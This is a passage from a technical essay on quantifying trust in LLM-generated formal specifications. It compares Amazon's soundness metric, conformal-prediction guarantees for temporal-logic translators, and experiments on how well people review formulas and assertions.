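Ten errors are also too few to estimate either rate precisely. For the error rate among accepted cases, the exact 95% interval is 2.7% to 10.0%. If the true rate were 2.7%, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing ten or more errors, and if it were 10.0%, there would be the same chance of seeing ten or fewer.

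Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 179 approvals as independent, but the same answers went through the service three times. As few as four different answers could account for all ten errors. If the three runs always agreed, there would be only about 60 independent approvals, and the interval would run from about 1% to 15%. For soundness, the exact interval is 98.9% to 99.7% even if every verdict is independent, so the test doesn't quite establish the claimed 99%.

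### How the share of valid answers matters

The error rate among accepted depends on what people submit. In the test, 67% of the answers were valid. The service approved 14.9% of these and 1.8% of the others. If v is the share of valid answers and those two approval rates stay the same, Bayes' rule gives

error rate among accepted = (1 − v) × 1.8% / (v × 14.9% + (1 − v) × 1.8%)

| Share of answers that are valid | Soundness | Error rate among accepted |
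|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 1.3% |
| 67% (the test) | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 99.1% | 10.7% |
| 25% | 98.7% | 26.5% |
| 10% | 98.4% | 51.9% |

With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, a user could be more than 99% confident in an approved answer. With one that is right 10% of the time, most approvals would be wrong, but soundness would still be above 98%. If every submitted answer were wrong, every approval would be wrong too, and soundness would still be 98.2%.

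Under these assumptions, an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is valid by about 8.3, the ratio of the two approval rates, whatever the starting odds. An operator can estimate the starting odds by labeling a sample of its own chatbot's answers. It should do this separately for different kinds of question, because a chatbot may be right about baggage limits nearly every time but about refunds after a death in the family only half the time. A "Valid" verdict would then deserve much less trust on such refunds than on baggage limits.

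The ratio of 8.3 may differ in practice. An and colleagues caution that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models really make.

### What agreement among models bought

An and colleagues also ran the service with a single translation of each answer, which shows what the requirement for agreement contributed. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported the same comparison on a slightly smaller set of answers in the first version of the paper, which has the same title.

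| Version and setting | Soundness | Recall | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, one translation | 98.6% | 31.7% | 22 of 354 (6.2%) |
| 2025, three in agreement | 99.2% | 15.6% | 13 of 176 (7.4%) |
| Later, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 of 344 (7.8%) |
| Later, three in agreement | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |

In the later test, requiring agreement removed 63% of the wrong approvals, but also 47% of the correct ones. If AWS had instead kept the single translation and withheld approvals at random until 179 were left, about 14 of those would have been wrong. Soundness would have been 99.2%, which also meets the company's 99% target. Most of the gain in soundness therefore came from approving fewer answers.

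The error rate among accepted items fell from 7.8% to 5.6% in one test, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and the rate rose in the 2025 test. The two tests don't show that agreement made an approval more trustworthy.

One likely reason is that all three language models translate the answer into the terms of the same policy model. If the policy model contains a wrong rule, three perfect translations will lead to the same wrong verdict. A shared cause of error also limited the benefit of a monitor in the robot example.

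The models may also make the same mistakes with the answer. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) had a small fine-tuned model translate each problem in a logic benchmark ten times, and grouped the equivalent translations. A translation from the largest group was correct 25.9% of the time, barely better than one picked at random (24.1%). For more than two-thirds of the problems, none of the ten was correct, so no voting method could have picked a correct one. Three different models probably share fewer mistakes than ten samples from one small model, so Amazon's service should do better.

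Amazon's service compares the translations themselves, which is a stricter test than comparing the verdicts they lead to. LINC, an older system in An and colleagues' comparison, takes several translations from one model and holds a vote on the solver's verdicts. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) illustrates how a formula with a "greater than" sign reversed can get the same verdict as the correct formula. LINC still had only one wrong approval in 76, but it approved just 6.6% of the valid answers and failed to produce a formalization for 696 of the 1,689 inputs. One error in 76 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 7%, so the data don't show which system's approvals are more reliable.

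The confidence score is easy to misread for the same reason. AWS says it represents how certain the service is about a translation, and that 1.0 means all the models agreed. All 179 approvals at the default setting had a score of 1.0, and 5.6% of them were wrong.

### Which decision each rate serves

An and colleagues chose soundness because their customers, who run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, asked how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. The joint error rate is the right measure of that. At 10,000 requests a day, a rate of 0.6% means about 59 wrong approvals. If each costs the company $100, the expected cost is about $5,900 a day, or 59 cents per request, which an operator can weigh against the savings from using a chatbot.

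The error rate among accepted answers isn't enough to settle this question. If a service approved every request and 1% of its approvals were wrong, it would produce 100 wrong approvals a day, more than Amazon's service does with its 5.6% error rate. Rejected answers can go to a member of staff or back to the chatbot for revision, which makes low recall less of a problem.

Revision weakens the bound because soundness applies to each verdict, and each revised answer gets a new verdict. With three rounds of revision, a request can receive four verdicts, so its chance of ending in a wrong approval could be up to four times the rate per verdict. In an experiment with policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

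It is unclear how many such approvals are correct. In another experiment that allowed up to ten rounds, the number of approved answers rose from 55 to 123 out of 522. The 522 included answers to 14 questions that the source documents couldn't answer, and the service approved one of those. An and colleagues otherwise relied on language models to judge the revised answers. The published percentages imply that a panel of three models rejected about 53 of the 123. But a similar panel also rejected most of the valid answers in the main test, so many of the 53 may be correct.

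A customer-service representative looking at an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong. An and colleagues introduce the service with this person in mind, saying that representatives should be able to rely on an answer because those the service reports as valid are valid. They later argue that at 99.4% soundness, "Valid" verdicts are reliable enough to reduce the burden of review. But the case for skipping a review depends on the error rate among approved answers, which is 5.6%, or about one in 18. The 2025 version confused the two rates in its definition. Bayless and colleagues described soundness as the probability that content classified as valid is actually valid, but calculated it by dividing by all decisions. The later version defines soundness correctly.

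An engineer with a verified formula is in the representative's position, since the formula has already passed. The engineer's calculations for the robot should use the error rate among accepted formulas, adjusted for how often the translator is right on the project's own requirements. The engineer can't calculate that rate from soundness alone, but can calculate it from the four counts that An and colleagues publish. For ten requirements with error rates like those in the test, an engineer who mistook soundness for confidence would put the chance of at least one error at no more than 6%. With the correct rate, the bound is 56%.

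## Calibrated translators: what a statistical guarantee certifies

An engineer who wants to know how often approvals from Amazon's service are wrong has to work it out from test results. Some researchers have tried the reverse, where the user first names an acceptable error rate and the software uses checked examples to set a standard strict enough to meet it. Two such systems handle temporal logic formulas, and both rely on conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s.

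### Calibration examples, scores and a threshold

The method starts with calibration examples, which are inputs with known correct answers, and a score that measures how badly an answer seems to fit its input. Suppose an engineer has 99 requirements with formulas that experts have confirmed. The engineer scores these formulas and takes the 95th smallest score as a threshold. For a new requirement, the translator keeps every candidate formula that scores at or below the threshold. The probability that this set contains the correct formula is at least 95%.

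The guarantee follows from ranking the 99 example scores together with the score of the new requirement's correct formula, which nobody knows yet. If the new requirement is no different in kind from the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95 and therefore no higher than the threshold. In general, with n examples and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

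"No different in kind" stands for an assumption called exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 requirements is equally likely, so nothing singles out the new one. Random draws from a single source satisfy it. It fails if the calibration sentences describe warehouse robots and the new one describes a hospital robot, or if the vendor has replaced the model since calibration.

The argument assumes nothing about the quality of the score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, although the sets are then useless. Even a fairly small set is awkward for a verifier, which needs one formula. One of the two systems narrows the set by asking for help, and the other either accepts a single formula or returns nothing.

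### Building a formula by asking questions

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, have language models build an LTL formula piece by piece:

1. The main model, GPT-4o, sees the instruction, the robot's skills and the formula so far. It names the next piece, which is either an operator or a basic statement such as "the robot has picked up box 1". It answers ten times. Software discards invalid answers, merges synonyms and treats each remaining answer's share as the model's confidence in it.
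2. The software keeps every answer whose share reaches a calibrated threshold. If only one is left, it joins the formula.
3. If several are left, a second model, DeepSeek v3, answers the same question in the same way. The software keeps only the answers on both models' lists.
4. If there are still several, a person picks one. If none is right, the person stops the process and the attempt counts as a failure.

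The threshold comes from 200 instructions with known correct formulas. For each one, the software finds the step where either model had the least confidence in the correct piece, and uses that value to score the whole formula. Calibrating each step separately would break the exchangeability assumption, because each question depends on earlier answers. It would also weaken the guarantee, since ten steps with a 5% chance of error each could add up to a 50% chance of a wrong formula. Scoring whole formulas lets Sundarsingh and colleagues claim that, for instructions from the same source, the chance of a correct translation is at least 1 − α.

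They tested this with delivery and transport instructions, such as "Never pick up crate 8".

| Target | Correct, two models | Formulas that needed a person | Correct, one model | Formulas that needed a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

The results are close to the targets, but each row comes from about 200 test translations per version, too few to distinguish a true success rate of 99% from 97% with much confidence. GPT-4o got 87.4% of a similar set of formulas right when it gave its most frequent answer at every step. At the 95% target, the two-model version needed no human help, so the improvement there seems to come from the second model.

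This guarantee is more useful to an engineer than Amazon's soundness figure because it sets a minimum success rate. If at least 95% of all instructions end in a correct formula, at most 5% of the finished formulas can be wrong, regardless of how many attempts people stopped. The engineer can use α as an upper limit on the average chance that a finished formula is wrong. For ten requirements at the 99% target, the chance of at least one error is at most 10%.

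The proof assumes a "benign user", someone who always picks the right answer when it is among the options. Suppose people get one in five of the formulas they help with wrong. At the 99% target, they help with 4% of formulas in the two-model version, so their mistakes would add 0.8 percentage points to the 1% error rate the target allows. In the one-model version they help with 36.5%, and their mistakes would add 7.3 points. The theorem does not depend on the second model, but in practice the second model limits the errors a careless user can add.

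A translation counts as correct here if it is correct according to whoever wrote the calibration formulas. One test instruction says to avoid region 5 until reaching street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the delivery must wait until the robot has reached the street, or that it need not wait. Sundarsingh and colleagues counted the reading they had intended as correct and the other as an error. They acknowledge that translation may get worse if the user reads such sentences differently from the person who calibrated the system.

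Many of the errors were misplaced parentheses, and at least some of these were harmless. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote a formula that requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step onward, which is only stricter than the instruction. Such formulas still count as failures under the guarantee, so α is a conservative bound on the chance of a harmful error.

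### Accepting a formula or abstaining

Wang and colleagues leave the translator as it is. Their system, SCP-NL2TL, takes the finished formula and decides whether to accept it. The decision depends on the average of two scores:

- *Back-translation.* GPT-5.2 puts the formula into English, and GPT-5.4 rates how well the result matches the original instruction.
- *Repeated sampling.* The translator translates the instruction five times, and software finds the largest group of equivalent formulas. The smaller the group, the worse the score.

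In one example, an object had to overlap another for ten time units, starting at some moment between times 12 and 17. The translator wrote this interval as 20 to 30 units after that moment instead of 0 to 10. The English version of the formula contained the same wrong numbers, the judging model marked the timing as a mismatch, and the system withheld the formula.

To set its threshold, the system uses n calibration translations that software has compared with reference formulas. It chooses the most lenient threshold for which

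(calibration errors accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 calibration examples and an error budget of 10%, the calibration procedure may accept up to 19 errors on those examples, because (19 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just under 10%. The added 1s account for the new translation, which may also be wrong.

In the proof, we again add the new translation to the 200 others. We then hold out each of the 201 in turn and set the threshold using the other 200. That threshold accepts at most 19 errors among those 200, so a held-out error can be accepted only if it is one of the 20 best-scoring errors among all 201 translations. Therefore, at most 20 of the 201 can be both wrong and accepted when held out. If the translations are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 201, so its chance of being wrong and accepted is at most 20/201.

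This limits the joint error rate, the measure behind Amazon's 99%, and not the error rate among accepted formulas, because the underlying theorem does not cover the second. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves the theorem for any bounded measure of harm that cannot increase as the rule becomes more cautious. It also shows that without this condition the same procedure can miss its target by almost any amount. The joint error rate meets the condition because a stricter threshold can only remove accepted errors. The error rate among accepted formulas, however, can rise. If a threshold accepts ten formulas, one of them wrong, a stricter threshold might keep only two, including the wrong one, which would raise the rate from 10% to 50%.

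The theorem's guarantee for sets of formulas also doesn't apply to single formulas. Wang and colleagues tested a rule that accepts single formulas using the ordinary conformal threshold, which is meant to make a set likely to contain the right answer. In tests with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds explicit time intervals to temporal logic, the joint error rate exceeded the budget in 13 of 18 settings. In the worst LTL test, the rule accepted about 91 wrong formulas per 150 instructions, although the nominal error rate was 5%.

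### From a joint budget to a discount

Wang and colleagues tested a weak translator, GPT-5.2 with twenty examples in its prompt, and a stronger one, a small LLaMA model fine-tuned for SpaTiaL, a logic for spatial relations between objects. The highest error rate the guarantee allows among accepted formulas is the 10% error budget divided by the share of formulas accepted.

| Translator and logic | Wrong before selection | Accepted at a 10% budget | Highest error rate among accepted |
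|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, STL | 48% | 34.7% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2, LTL | 50% to 65% | none | – |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA, SpaTiaL | about 15% | 88.9% | 11% |

The guarantee in the first row supports only about 71% confidence in an accepted formula, not the 90% an engineer might infer from "10% risk". That is still better than the 52% without selection. But if a project had ten accepted formulas, each with an independent error chance of about 29%, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 97%.

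The 29% worst case is also plausible, because the rule picks the most lenient threshold it can and so tends to use up its error budget. When Wang and colleagues calibrated separately for three levels of difficulty in STL, the joint error rate averaged 6.9%, 9.7% and 9.4%. The rule would use up the budget even with a score that perfectly separated correct formulas from wrong ones. If the translator were wrong 48% of the time, the system would accept all the correct formulas and then add wrong ones until it reached the budget. It would accept 62% of the formulas, and 16% of those would be wrong. With a score unrelated to correctness, it would accept a random 21%, of which 48% would be wrong. With the actual score, it accepts 34.7%, which is closer to the 21% for a worthless score than to the 62% for a perfect one.

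The fine-tuned translator did better mainly because it made fewer mistakes before selection. On its easiest instructions, only 3.7% of formulas were wrong, so it would have met a 10% budget without selection. Selection mattered on its hardest instructions, where 30.9% were wrong. The system rejected about 23% of those formulas and cut the joint error rate to 8.8%, which means about 11% of the accepted formulas were wrong.

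As with Amazon's service, agreement between repeated translations was weak evidence of correctness. When GPT-5.2's five STL translations disagreed, the formula was wrong 77.8% of the time, but when all five agreed, it was still wrong 37.5% of the time. No score can detect some of these errors, because the benchmark pairs some instructions with conflicting references. Back-translation detected a few of the others, but given one right and one wrong formula from the unanimous group, it rated the wrong one as more suspicious only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

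### The lowest error rate that examples can certify

A user can ask for a smaller budget than 10%, but the calibration examples limit how small it can be. The system has to accept all formulas with the same score together. The strictest threshold that accepts anything therefore accepts every formula that shares the best score. If L0 of the calibration formulas in this group are wrong, the rule requires

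(L0 + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The left side is the lower limit, which the engineer can calculate before using the translator. Below this limit, the system abstains on every input.

Wang and colleagues report the floors for 600 calibration examples. Repeated sampling alone has a floor of 27.0% in STL. With five samples, every unanimous translation gets the same perfect score, and the floor implies that 161 of these translations were wrong. Back-translation produces finer scores and lowers the floor to 5.8%, and averaging the two scores lowers it to 4.8%. The fine-tuned translator has a floor of 0.8%.

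Even if no formula in the best-scoring group is wrong, the smallest error budget that can be guaranteed is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples. A budget of 1% therefore needs at least 99 examples, and the doubt of 10^-4 that Rushby suggests for wrong formalization needs at least 9,999. The same limit applies to the failure rate in Sundarsingh and colleagues' method, so their 200 examples could not support a meaningful success target above about 99.5%.

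More examples lower the floor only if the best-scoring group is free of errors. With the averaged score in STL, 28 of the 600 formulas had the best score but were wrong. Ten times as many examples would probably include about 280 such formulas, which would leave the floor near 4.7%. To lower it, the engineer would need a better scoring method or a better translator.

The 9,999 examples also give a weaker guarantee than the 30,000 that the 3/n rule requires for the same rate. The 3/n limit holds with 95% confidence, whereas the conformal guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn. The conformal guarantee also still limits a joint rate, the share of all formulas that are both accepted and wrong. If the system accepted 34.7% of formulas, keeping the error rate among the accepted ones below 10^-4 would take about 28,800 examples, with no errors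 in the best-scoring group.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid rule of this type, so 9,999 may not be the final figure for joint error. An engineer could also get below the floor by discarding accepted formulas at random, but, as with Amazon's soundness, this lowers only the joint rate, and the remaining formulas are just as likely to be wrong as before.

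### When the instructions change

Both groups of researchers tested what happens when a project changes after calibration. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated their system on delivery tasks, then gave it instructions about sending data, talking to people and exploring. With targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, only 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5% of the formulas were correct, respectively. At the 99% target, the failure rate was 15.5%, more than 15 times the 1% the user had allowed.

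The system gave little sign of trouble, since the share of formulas that needed human help rose only from 4% to 6%. Most errors occurred because the right answer was missing from one or both models' lists, so a person could not have chosen it.

Wang and colleagues tested a milder change by calibrating their system on STL instructions of one difficulty level, with a 10% error budget, and running it on another level without recalibrating. They write that the joint error rate rose to between 10.9% and 15.1% in all six combinations. In their published results, this holds for only four, and the other two stayed below the budget at 6.4% and 8.3%.

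It is also unclear how much of the excess comes from the change in difficulty. In the same test, the system exceeded the budget on the middle and hardest levels even when calibrated on those levels, with joint error rates of 12.5% and 13.7%. The guarantee should have applied there, and both rates were below 10% in the main experiment.

SCP-NL2TL also filters out unfamiliar instructions before translating them. The filter converts each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its distance from its nearest neighbors among known instructions. It rejects an instruction if this distance is greater than it is for about 95% of the calibration instructions. If the kind of instructions hasn't changed since calibration, the filter should therefore reject at most about 5% of them.

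| Calibrated on | Tested on | Joint error, no filter | Joint error, with filter | Turned away by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle | easiest | 10.9% | 2.6% | 39.5% |
| hardest | easiest | 10.9% | 2.6% | 32.1% |
| middle | hardest | 12.3% | 7.6% | 25.3% |
| hardest | middle | 15.1% | 15.1% | 2.6% |

The filter brought three of the four excessive rates below the budget, but it rejected at least a quarter of the instructions to do so. It did not reduce the fourth rate, which was the worst, because instructions of medium difficulty look much like the hardest ones.

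A filter of this kind checks only the instruction, but the guarantee requires the triples of instruction, translation and correct formula to be exchangeable. If a vendor updates the model, the translations may change even though the instructions look the same. If a new team counts the current step in "within two steps" and the old team did not, the same sentence now has a different correct formula. Only new examples, checked by someone who knows what the new team means, would reveal that change.

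### What an average says about one formula

If nothing has changed since calibration, the guarantee is valid. However, it is an average over possible calibration samples and formulas, and the engineer has only one of each.

The true rate at which prediction sets contain the right answer depends on which calibration examples were drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this rate for ordinary conformal prediction when no two scores tie. With 1,000 examples and a 90% target, the rate is typically between 88% and 92%. With 200 examples and a 95% target, the same formula gives a range of about 92% to 98%. Someone who needs a firm limit can choose a stricter target or a larger sample, as with any other sampling error.

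The average over inputs is a harder problem. Suppose that 10% of a project's requirements contain "unless", that the translator gets all of those wrong and everything else right, and that the system accepts every formula. The joint error rate is 10%, so a guarantee of 10% is true. But the chance of error is 100% for a requirement with "unless" and zero for any other, so the 10% does not describe any individual formula. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), an average guarantee cannot rule out either this unevenness or unlucky calibration.

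A guarantee for each individual input would solve the problem, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why this is impossible without further assumptions. Their example is a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. A sample almost never contains another patient exactly like the one being treated, so the doctor can't use it to rule out that this patient is an exception. Earlier researchers had proved that any method with a guarantee for every patient must, on average, give infinitely wide ranges. For a translator, the nearest equivalent of an infinitely wide range is a set that contains almost every possible formula. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026)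 reaches a similar impossibility result by a different method.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, an error rate of at most 5% within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A method can meet it by keeping the overall error rate to 0.5%, since even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. They prove that no method can do substantially better. The same arithmetic applies to accepted formulas, which are also a group within the whole. Small groups require many examples. Keeping the error rate below 1% in every group that makes up at least 1% of requirements takes an overall rate of 10^-4, and so at least 9,999 examples.

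Naming a few groups in advance and calibrating each one separately is much easier. An engineer could have one threshold for requirements with exceptions, another for those with deadlines and a third for the rest. Wang and colleagues do this for their difficulty levels. Each group then has fewer examples and therefore often a higher floor. With 200 examples, the floor for the easiest LTL instructions was 18.4%. Somebody also has to think of the right groups. If the translator's weakness is a project's private use of the word "within", separate thresholds for exceptions and deadlines won't expose it.

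The engineer also knows things about the particular formula that the guarantee doesn't take into account, including its score. A formula that barely met the threshold probably deserves more doubt than one that passed easily, although both carry the same certificate. The engineer has to judge how far to adjust the average for such evidence, and conformal prediction offers no guarantee for that adjustment.

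## Experiments with people: what a human sign-off is worth

The obvious way to learn more about one particular formula is to have a person read it, compare it with the requirement and sign it off. The value of that approval depends on how often reviewers approve right formulas and how often they approve harmful ones. By Bayes' rule,

### Judging rules for capture the flag

Many researchers assume that people can read formulas well enough to check them. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) identified 25 papers from the previous decade that claimed people could interpret temporal logic. No paper had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

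Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods by their own account. Each participant saw a grid set up for a game of capture the flag, with a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. Blue wins by fetching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Participants chose one of three answers:

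- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

The last answer describes a harmful specification.

After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60, half of them valid. The specifications came as raw formulas, indented English versions, or decision trees. Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

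The specification's length, nesting and format made no significant difference, although participants said they preferred the English text. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28), but participants who had it were just as confident when wrong as when right. Education was a significant factor in the main analysis, but its simple correlation with the score was not significant.

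Whether the specification was valid mattered much more. Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, by 0.82 standard deviations, but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose, by 1.12. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer who checked the robot's formula this way would picture a robot braking at once, see that "eventually stopped" allows it, and approve the formula.

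### Misreading short formulas

People in that experiment could misunderstand the game as well as the logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested the logic almost by itself in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither he nor the audience noticed.

The researchers used answers from 90 students to find revealing questions, then asked three more groups a selection of them. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, and judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula.

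| Group | Wrong, formula to English | Wrong, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which favors having a machine write and a person check. But the researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, still misread about one formula in seven, even though the formulas were far shorter than many real specifications.

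One of the commonest mistakes was to add or drop an "always". The formula that caused most of these errors among readers concerned a red light:

red → X X X red

The formula has no G in front, so it requires only that the light be on at step 3 if it is on at step 0. Many people read it as "whenever the light is on, it is on again three steps later". Suppose the light is on only at step 1. This run satisfies the formula, because the left side of the arrow is false at step 0, but it violates the misreading, which requires the light to be on at step 4.

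The same slip would be dangerous in the robot's specification. If the translator left out the G, the formula would be

obstacle → (stopped ∨ X stopped ∨ X X stopped)

A robot that starts with a clear path satisfies this formula even if it later drives into walls. A reviewer who mentally supplies the "always" will see the intended requirement and approve. Leaving out an "always" was also the most common mistake when people wrote formulas, so a reviewer may miss the error that another author is most likely to make.

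Readers also often treated "until" as the weak version, which doesn't promise that the second condition will ever come true. This mistake appears 34 times in the published counts for reading, more than any other. In their summary, however, Greenman and colleagues say the most common mistake was attaching the right condition to the wrong step. Misreading "until" is less dangerous for a sign-off, because a reviewer who wants the weak version and approves the ordinary one has accepted a formula that is too strong but not harmful.

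### What an approval does to a 5% doubt

To apply Bayes' rule, the engineer needs the approval rates for right and wrong specifications. Siu and colleagues present the difference as effect sizes and a chart without stating the rates, but participants' overall accuracy shows how bad the rates could be. Half the cases were valid, so accuracy on valid cases and accuracy on invalid cases must add up to about 91%. If every wrong answer on an invalid case was an approval, participants approved invalid specifications about nine percentage points more often than valid ones, and an approval should have increased doubt about the specification. Some of those wrong answers were rejections for the wrong reason, so the actual rates were better than this by an unknown amount.

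In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that check a function's result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions, one correct and one incorrect for each of 26 short functions, so the mistakes were the models' own rather than planted. Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, so they approved the other 51.0%.

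Suppose a reviewer with these rates reads 1,000 formulas, of which 50 are harmful. The reviewer approves about 702 of the 950 right formulas and about 26 of the 50 harmful ones. Among the approved formulas, 3.5% are harmful, so the sign-off lowers the doubt from 5% to 3.5%. If a successful proof had already raised the doubt to 7.3%, as in the earlier example, the approval would lower it to about 5.2%.

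The reviewer would also reject about 272 formulas, 91% of them correct, so the modest gain in confidence would come with a lot of unnecessary rework.

Results differed widely between functions, which the average does not show. Kaufman and colleagues studied several functions more closely, mostly because people did much better on one version of the assertion than on the other.

| What the function does | Correct assertion approved | Incorrect assertion approved | Doubt after approval, starting at 5% |
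|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the items two lists share | 92% | 90% | 4.9% |
| Matches parentheses | 18% | 18% | 4.8% |
| Finds two numbers closer than a threshold | 77% | 82% | 5.3% |
| Tests a condition on integers | 82% | 25% | 1.6% |
| All 26 functions | 74% | 51% | 3.5% |

Only about 14 people judged each assertion, so the rates for single functions are rough. But the top two rows show two ways a sign-off can be nearly worthless. In one, reviewers approved almost everything. In the other, they rejected 82% of the faulty assertions, but they rejected the correct ones just as often.

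The faulty assertion about shared items looked plausible. The function should list each shared item once, but the assertion required duplicates from the first list to remain. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it would reject the correct answer, [1], and accept only [1, 1]. Nine out of ten people missed this error.

A reviewer who approved 74% of the right formulas would have to detect about 93% of the harmful ones to cut the doubt from 5% to 0.5%. Kaufman and colleagues measured a detection rate of 49%. Even a reviewer who approved every right formula would need to detect about 90% of the harmful ones. Amster and colleagues' automatic checker detected 94.5% of the faulty Dafny specifications, but those faults were mostly planted and may have been easier to spot.

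Adding reviewers is an inefficient substitute. If seven people with the average rates each approved a formula independently, their approvals would cut the doubt slightly more than tenfold. However, they would unanimously approve only about 12% of the right formulas. Their mistakes also wouldn't be independent, since some assertions fool nearly everyone.

Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't help much either. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether people were right or wrong. The time they took was slightly more informative. People who caught a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted one.

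Kaufman and colleagues called an assertion incorrect if it rejected some correct result, which makes it too strong or incomparable. An assertion that was only too weak counted as correct, and participants rated separately how completely it described the function. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of bugs the assertion could detect. The 3.5% therefore depends on using a detection rate for assertions that reject correct results as the rate for specifications that permit too much. The capture-the-flag results suggest that people may do worse on the second kind.

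### Examples, counterexamples and plain English

Several researchers have tried to make the reviewer's job easier. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) repeated a simplified version of the capture-the-flag experiment with 55 new participants and only two possible answers, valid or invalid. This time, some participants had to draw three routes that satisfied the specification and won before calling it valid, or one that satisfied it and lost before calling it invalid. For one group, software also checked whether each route satisfied the specification.

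Accuracy was 66% without the software check, 67% with it, and 62% in a control group that drew nothing. The differences were not significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. Guessing would give 50%, so scores were higher than in the earlier experiment partly because there were fewer answers to choose from. The bias toward approving was not significant this time. If reviewers were 65% accurate on both right and harmful formulas, an approval would lower a 5% chance that a formula is harmful to 2.8%.

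The drawings help explain why the exercise failed. Without the software check, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. On invalid specifications, people who answered wrongly were more likely than others to have drawn routes that satisfied the specification. They had understood the rules well enough to find winning routes, but finding three of them doesn't rule out a losing one. One participant looked for failures by imagining a robot that was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such cases, or having software find and display them.

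Plain-English comments describing an assertion also made no significant difference overall, even when they were exact. Kaufman and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that they would help. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, the odds of a correct judgment were 42% lower than with an exact comment. People who saw an incomplete comment were also more confident than those who saw none, at 4.25 out of 5 against 3.99.

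This is a warning for systems that explain their own formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa, for example, asked their language models for short explanations linking each part of a requirement to part of the formula, so that people without training in logic could check the result. If the translator leaves a deadline out of the formula but mentions it in the explanation, the explanation will make the formula look right.

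Another approach asks people to judge example runs instead of formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), software keeps a large set of candidate formulas and looks for runs that satisfy one candidate but not another. The user says whether each run is acceptable. The software might show a run in which the robot stops ten steps after detecting an obstacle. A user who rejects this run rules out "eventually stopped" without reading any logic.

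In tests on 36 target formulas, the software identified every one when it compared all the candidates, using on average about six labels beyond an initial ten. But a program played the user and labeled every run correctly. Each label removes all the candidates that conflict with it, so a single wrong label would remove the right formula. If a person mislabeled 5% of runs, independently, the chance of getting all 16 labels right would be 44%, and at a 1% error rate it would be 85%. Experiments with people would have to establish which error rate is more realistic.

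Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) recommends showing domain experts examples that satisfy or violate a specification, but its experiment measures how well language models generate the examples. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) tested seven master's students, who succeeded at 85.7% of their verification tasks with an AI tool. However, the students were writing specifications rather than reviewing them, and they had tests that would pass only if the specification was correct, which a reviewer of a newly translated requirement does not have.

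### From the laboratory to a real signature

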